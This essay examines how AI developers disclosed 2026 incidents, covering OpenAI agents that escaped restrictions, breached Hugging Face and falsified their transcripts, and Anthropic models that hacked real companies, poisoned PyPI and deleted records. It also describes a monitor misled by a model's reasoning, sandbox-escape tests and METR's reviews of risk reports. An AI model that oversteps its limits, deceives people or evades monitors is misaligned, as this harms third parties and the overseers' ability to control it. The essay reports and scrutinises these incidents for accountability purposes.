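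Although OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, people inside the company had known for weeks that agents were escaping their restrictions. They had no particular reason to expect an attack on another company, but OpenAI could have disclosed this dangerous behaviour in June, or at least in its first statement, and it did neither. Its August summary mentions the sighting in May but not the alarm on 27 June, which appears only in the longer report.

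OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were open in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar.

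OpenAI has not explained why the team that saw the board in May did not get the message to the people responsible for security, or why on-call staff let the June run continue. It says it is still reviewing how it responded. It is also unclear why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed many of the agents unexpectedly, but neither they nor OpenAI identified it. The attack might have gone considerably further if those agents had kept running.

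### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. These six closely matched questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

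The agreement left out three of METR's other questions: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July because agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and last attacked Hugging Face in any meaningful way on 13 July. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July, when almost all of the transcripts were produced. OpenAI's limits were sensible for a study of the attack itself, but they excluded the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, two of the subjects on which OpenAI had most to lose from an outside account.

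The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of raw chain of thought, while their private report had more than 100. It also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

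The investigators could not run the research prototype because OpenAI had locked it away. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the work.

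### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices. When they arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and part of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries from the board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had too little time and did not know how complete the data was.

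On 3 August, they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records, but said they were also willing to publish with the records they had, as long as they could describe the limits of those records. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the additional records would take substantial extra time, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue the analysis.

During that second visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author for only three of those 15. By itself, such a small sample is compatible with a true share of traceable messages anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but the result led them to warn in their second draft that they might be missing important events.

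OpenAI then repeated the test on a much larger sample of 2,000 messages. It picked out about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced a quarter of those to the transcripts it had shared. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back again and, on 15 and 16 August, gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. When the investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and linked six more to an agent in the set.

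The additional records changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They could also now trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it. If they had published after the first two days, they would have missed one of the most worrying facts in the report, and readers could not have known it was missing.

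OpenAI deserves some credit for checking the outside investigators' objection and, once it found they were right, spending staff time on fixing the problem during a crisis. It also had an incentive to fix it, because a report that warned of missing evidence would have reassured the public less. The investigators could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, so their main leverage was their willingness to put the gaps in writing.

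Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They write that this "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They don't identify the judgment calls, so readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The concern seems more likely to have affected tone and emphasis, such as the report's warm praise for OpenAI's cooperation, than the count of 700 agents.

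## Damaging findings that companies published themselves

Five days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, though none of the three had complained. The two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's statement is therefore some of the best available evidence that a company will voluntarily publish damaging facts about its models.

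### Three break-ins that went unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents involving three different models. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability for developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

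Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it carried on after eventually recognising that the system was real.

Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.

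The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic discovered it. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, and it gives that statement as the reason. It had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published six days after the discovery.

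The delay arose because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its follow-up dated 31 August, explains. The break-ins came from six of the 141,006 runs it searched in July. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

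A company acting purely on principle had as much reason to search in April as in July. By late July, OpenAI had shown that such break-ins could happen and become public. Irregular and at least two victims soon knew about Anthropic's break-ins, so the company could hardly count on keeping them secret. The timing of Anthropic's search is consistent with fear of later exposure, but also with the simpler possibility that nobody there had thought to look before.

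Reputation probably affected the wording more than the decision to publish. Anthropic listed several ways in which its case was milder than OpenAI's, including that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. Legal duty seems the weakest explanation, because Anthropic cites none and a duty to warn the victims wouldn't have required a long public post. Anthropic also urged other developers to run the same search, which could reveal more dangers, spread the embarrassment to other companies, or both.

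### Meta's admission after a leak

On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test. Meta's statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that it involved no sophisticated hacking.

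The Information reported the incident before Meta did, earlier the same day, according to The News. Mann's article, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

It is unclear when the breach happened, how Meta found it, or whether the Hugging Face breach prompted a search. Irregular could plausibly have alerted Meta, because it knew by 27 July that its test environment had been open to the internet and had good reason to check its work for other clients. If so, Meta's discovery resulted from Anthropic's search, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted.

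The timing is evidence that Meta made its admission because it had been exposed. Meta may have been preparing a statement anyway, but it would probably not have chosen to release it that week. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta had launched its first coding agent the day before the admission. Two days after the admission, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's safeguards and monitoring. This case is very weak evidence of voluntary disclosure.

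### What Mythos 5 did in the British government's tests

AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

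In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The Hugging Face breach did not prompt the discovery. AISI published its account a week after stopping the runs. It caught the problem much sooner than Anthropic had caught its own because somebody was watching the network traffic, although nobody was watching the test itself.

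In its report, AISI gives outside evidence about Anthropic's model and also admits its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. AISI also concedes that it was too slow to reconsider unrestricted internet access as models improved. It probably couldn't have kept the incident quiet, because the malicious code was on a public website and a member of the public had already become suspicious. We therefore can't infer much from AISI's promptness about whether it acted from principle.

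The report was awkward for Anthropic because, five days earlier, the company had described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told they were offline. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, and Mythos 5 had still tried to deceive real people. AISI couldn't tell how far the agent understood that they were real, but an accidental connection could no longer fully explain the model's behaviour.

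### What Anthropic corrected in September

In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from different points in the PyPI attack, adding clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company published the transcript so that outsiders could check this analysis.

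In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model had stopped on its own. When researchers reran that model, it usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its July statement.

All three corrections made the incidents look worse. Anthropic said it had wanted to publish quickly, and six days was a short time for this kind of analysis. Three corrections are too few to show that the first account was slanted, but the basic facts reported in July held up much better than the reassuring interpretation.

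Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting records for an independent investigation that Anthropic was arranging with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

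At least seven months passed between the January incident and its publication. Anthropic improved its own disclosure because it expected METR to investigate, before METR had reported anything. Fear of exposure is a stronger explanation here than in July, because METR was due to receive the transcripts and might well have found the incident itself.

In the September assessment, Anthropic also wrote that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" and had not tried to coordinate with other agents. Readers could easily take this reassurance too broadly, because it applied only to the four incidents under discussion. Anthropic had set AISI's incident aside for a later assessment. AISI had already reported that a Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and that one agent left messages inviting others to collaborate.

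### Failures visible only from inside

In the September assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that did slightly worse on alignment tests, because employees found it much more usable. Only the other version had practised on tasks meant to teach it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks from training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

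An outsider could have tested the released model for months without learning this. They would have needed the rejected version, the training records or an employee willing to talk.

Anthropic made similar admissions in its August follow-up. In some training runs, the company had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. METR had asked OpenAI for assurances about this kind of problem when testing GPT-5. Anthropic also disclosed that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks that rewarded cheating.

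Anthropic also reported that one of its monitors, when run on the PyPI attack, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Outsiders often ask for access to a model's reasoning, but in this case the reasoning made an attack harder to detect.

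Principle explains these admissions better than it explains the July statement, because outsiders would hardly have known what to ask. Anthropic did have something to gain, since it used the difficulty of testing and training safe models to argue for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development. But it could have made that argument without describing its own release decision.

### A bad score for the previous model

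In November, Anthropic published results from Siren, a test in which it deliberately weakens the sandbox and leaves something useful outside. Mythos 5 misused credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*). An outside tester could build a similar test, but would need Anthropic's permission to run it on these models without safeguards.

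The 25.8% figure is damaging, but Anthropic published it two weeks after releasing a much better model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) had already presented the new model's lower tendency to escape as one of its improvements. Anthropic's interest in its reputation can explain this disclosure, with little need to assume that it acted on principle. A small disclosure in a card for Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain that way. Anthropic reported there "for transparency" that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files, and that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

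Anthropic separately counts reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The 25.8% figure covers only unjustified use, for which Mythos 5.1 scored 12.7%.

The improvement looks less complete on the broadest measure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. The newest models seldom misuse what they find there. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

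Some of the improvement might also come from models recognising the test. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results in the Mythos 5.2 card make it unclear how often that happens. Even when Anthropic voluntarily publishes an unflattering number, readers can be left unsure how much better the replacement is.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

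Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a fix, and then publishes the details. This is much harder when the flaw is in the mathematics of a cryptographic method, because no single maker can fix it and everyone using the method has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. Anyone with a working attack could use it on systems that hadn't switched. If the weakness affected the secrecy of messages, an attacker could also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier, and changing algorithms later wouldn't protect it.

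Publishing everything would therefore have helped attackers before most defenders could respond. Defenders mainly need to know that they should migrate and which standards are safe, and the announcement included both. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped them decide which systems to migrate first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

Anthropic has published some such findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. This contrast suggests that Anthropic's secrecy in December was a response to the danger.

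Secrecy has drawbacks, though. In one notice on 2 December, the US government called the discoveries a significant threat, but in another that day it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The public can't reconcile them either without more details. The Rupture Brief also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

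Secrecy may not last long anyway. If two companies found weaknesses independently within months, a third developer could plausibly do the same.

The timing of the public statement is little evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI acted on principle. The government had attributed the discoveries to American AI companies three days earlier, so the two companies may have expected to be identified. They also had a reputational reason to disclose the findings, which showed how capable their models were. They cited no legal duty. Their earlier private report to the government is better evidence of principle, because there is no sign that anyone outside the companies had discovered the weaknesses.

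But the companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates would probably help an attacker much less than the methods would, and outsiders need the dates to check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could have promised to publish the dates once the affected systems had moved to safer cryptography, but their statement contains no such promise.

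## Anthropic's risk reports and what METR concluded from the private versions

Readers who see only the public version of a risk report can't tell how fairly it summarises what the company knows. METR can judge this better because Anthropic has repeatedly shown it unpublished material behind the reports and answered its questions. METR has usually agreed with Anthropic about how much risk there was, but several times it found that the company had described its evidence too favourably.

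### A wrong answer about training

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or escaping to run on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months, and Anthropic revised its report several times during the review.

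METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, much as it had with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described the matter publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

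METR does not explain why the first answer was wrong. Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself once it looked, which fits poor internal communication better than concealment. But even an honest company can evidently give an outsider a wrong answer about its own training, and a follow-up question was enough to correct this one. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

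The correction weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so signs of a dangerous motive would probably have appeared. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn during training not to write such thoughts down, especially if training penalised it for writing them. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

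Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other objections before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It then reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section covers the risk that a model could do scientific research by itself and so speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic used the automation of AI research as its early indicator for the automation of research in general.

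Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the most sceptical answer the 16 employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. All 16 could therefore have put the chance at just under 50%, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

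Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it.

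One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up. The survey also began with a statement that employees' replies would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both the statement and the heading might have encouraged lower estimates of what the model could do.

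In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that, after months of use, nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

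METR also thought that Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. AI progress could become much faster without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research.

METR published two versions of this review. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make a planned correction, and so raises no issues with how the company presented its evidence. METR is right to recommend reading the original, because anyone judging Anthropic's candour needs to know what the company wrote before a reviewer objected.

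### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was using a threshold that captured more of METR's concern. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had no part in METR's later work on this question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in Anthropic's July policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
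2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early warning threshold. A doubled pace of progress could be the start of a feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones, leaving people less and less time to test each generation. The doubling isn't itself a catastrophe, so a company can cross the threshold while the risk from its current models is still low.

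Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the wording of the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

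METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". A reader could reasonably have taken that wording to mean 1.3, or any other figure clearly below the threshold.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

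The public had some earlier hints. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote in the August report that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to estimate the speed-up from outside the company, using Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

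Kwa presented this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, doubling each researcher's output doesn't double the pace of progress, because an experiment that takes half as long to write may still have to wait for computing time. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to measure the pace of progress.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews with employees. As usual, METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

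The team studying acceleration had far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment section. METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators. The acceleration team received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

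The date each model became available to most employees was especially useful, because someone who tracks progress by public launches misses models in internal use and may see the acceleration late or not at all.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

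acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ rate from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in the last year as it previously made in two years.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or how the index is built. A combined score has no natural unit like a metre, so researchers must make assumptions about the tasks' difficulty before they can compare gains among weak models with gains among strong ones. Under other assumptions about the spread of difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Models have also begun to reach the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

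The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and little other change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that the published estimate of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 in late September to about 1.7 in a later card, and then to METR's 1.9. Some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

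When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, for instance because the company went through a slow stretch before late 2025. In that case, 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmark scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress, and 1.4 could be too low. Which explanation is right matters because a speed-up of 1.4 would be well short of the threshold.

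Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far the gains carry over to more open-ended work.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

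METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

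In informal Slack polls, employees also reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold speedup in individual work can lead to a much smaller speedup in developing a new model, because training runs take as long as before and many of the extra experiments fail. METR's earlier randomised trials with software developers had also given it reason to doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

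The models were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration had so far come mostly from people working with AI.

The 80% figure leaves it uncertain whether Anthropic has met its second condition. Suppose the pace of progress has exactly doubled, and 80% of the increase is due to AI. Without the other causes, the pace would be

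1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old rate. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, that isn't quite enough, and the total acceleration would have to reach 2.25, which is well inside METR's confidence interval. If the doubling only has to be plausibly due to AI, as Cotra's summary suggests, 80% would probably do.

The first condition is also open to interpretation. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once progressed faster than it did in that period, the threshold is higher than METR's baseline implies. But if AI was already speeding up research by 2025, the baseline is too high, and Anthropic may have crossed the threshold sooner than the figures show.

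Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Given the uncertainty, the two statements are close. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that progress on the benchmarks had more than doubled. METR's "plausible" seems more accurate than a firm yes or no, especially for July, when Anthropic had less data.

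### The evidence readers can't see

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

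METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets from the same computing power), and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research down. The bottlenecks matter for forecasting because the acceleration of research may level off if some part of the work can't go faster, or compound if nothing holds it back.

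In 2025, Anthropic removed relatively little from its pilot report, and METR judged the redactions justified. The only redacted information material to METR's assessment was some details about the computing power used in training and how the two models differed. A year later, redaction was harder to avoid because of the subject. Evidence about what speeds up AI research is useful to competitors for much the same reason that it is useful to someone assessing the danger. With a weapons test, by contrast, a company can leave out the name of a pathogen and still explain how the test works.

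Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they covered commercially sensitive details that could show other companies how to speed up. This reason has some force even for readers who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because if the details helped other developers go faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. It would also help Anthropic's competitors catch up, so the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which one decided a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

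Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR's overall estimate of about two is very close to the 1.9 it got from the benchmarks, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed that estimate much, though it may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real or that AI was behind it.

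Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so outsiders cannot say whether the result would have been embarrassing. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

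### Misleading or merely brief?

One reading of the August report is that Anthropic misled the public by saying it hadn't reached a threshold while withholding its view that it plausibly had. Protecting secrets can't explain the omission, because a competitor would learn nothing useful from the words "roughly two". Anthropic later let METR publish the private wording, which suggests that it wasn't especially sensitive in August either. The company also stood to gain, since reporting that it was clearly below the threshold would attract less scrutiny than reporting that it might already have crossed a threshold it had set itself.

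The other reading is that Anthropic condensed an uncertain judgment into one sentence. Its central estimate was below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, so "not yet" was a fair statement of its best guess. It also told the public that it had become less confident, and it gave the fuller version to METR, which was likely to notice the difference.

The rest of the report fits this second reading better. Constantin notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a model that it had no plans to ship. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how much alarming information the company had volunteered, but cautioned that it might have silently left out the worst. If Anthropic had been trying to make the whole document reassuring, it would probably have first cut the disclosure that bioweapon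 filters were missing for eleven months.

It seems more likely that Anthropic meant to be brief, but the shorter wording removed the fact that readers most needed. An early warning threshold is useful only if the company also reports when it is close to being crossed. Similarly, a flood warning service that puts the chance of a flood at 45% shouldn't announce that no flood is expected, even though that is its best guess.

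Anthropic's other errors also made the evidence look more reassuring. It called the training pressure negligible, though it may not have been, and counted a missing survey answer as a reassuring one. METR was looking for unjustified reassurance, so it may have been less likely to notice places where Anthropic sounded too worried. Still, a person summarising doubtful evidence for an employer can easily interpret it in the employer's favour without meaning to deceive anyone, and the private versions gave METR a chance to catch this.

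The public did not get the correction until METR published its verdict, 113 days after the date that the August report covered. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic's models improved in that time by as much as they previously would have in more than seven months.

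## The terms on which outside assessors are let in

METR could correct Anthropic's account of its research only because Anthropic had let METR's staff in. A company that admits outside assessors usually decides what they may see, which employees they may question and how much of the result they may publish. Two equally skilled assessors can therefore reach very different findings if one has better terms.

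### Four companies and one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

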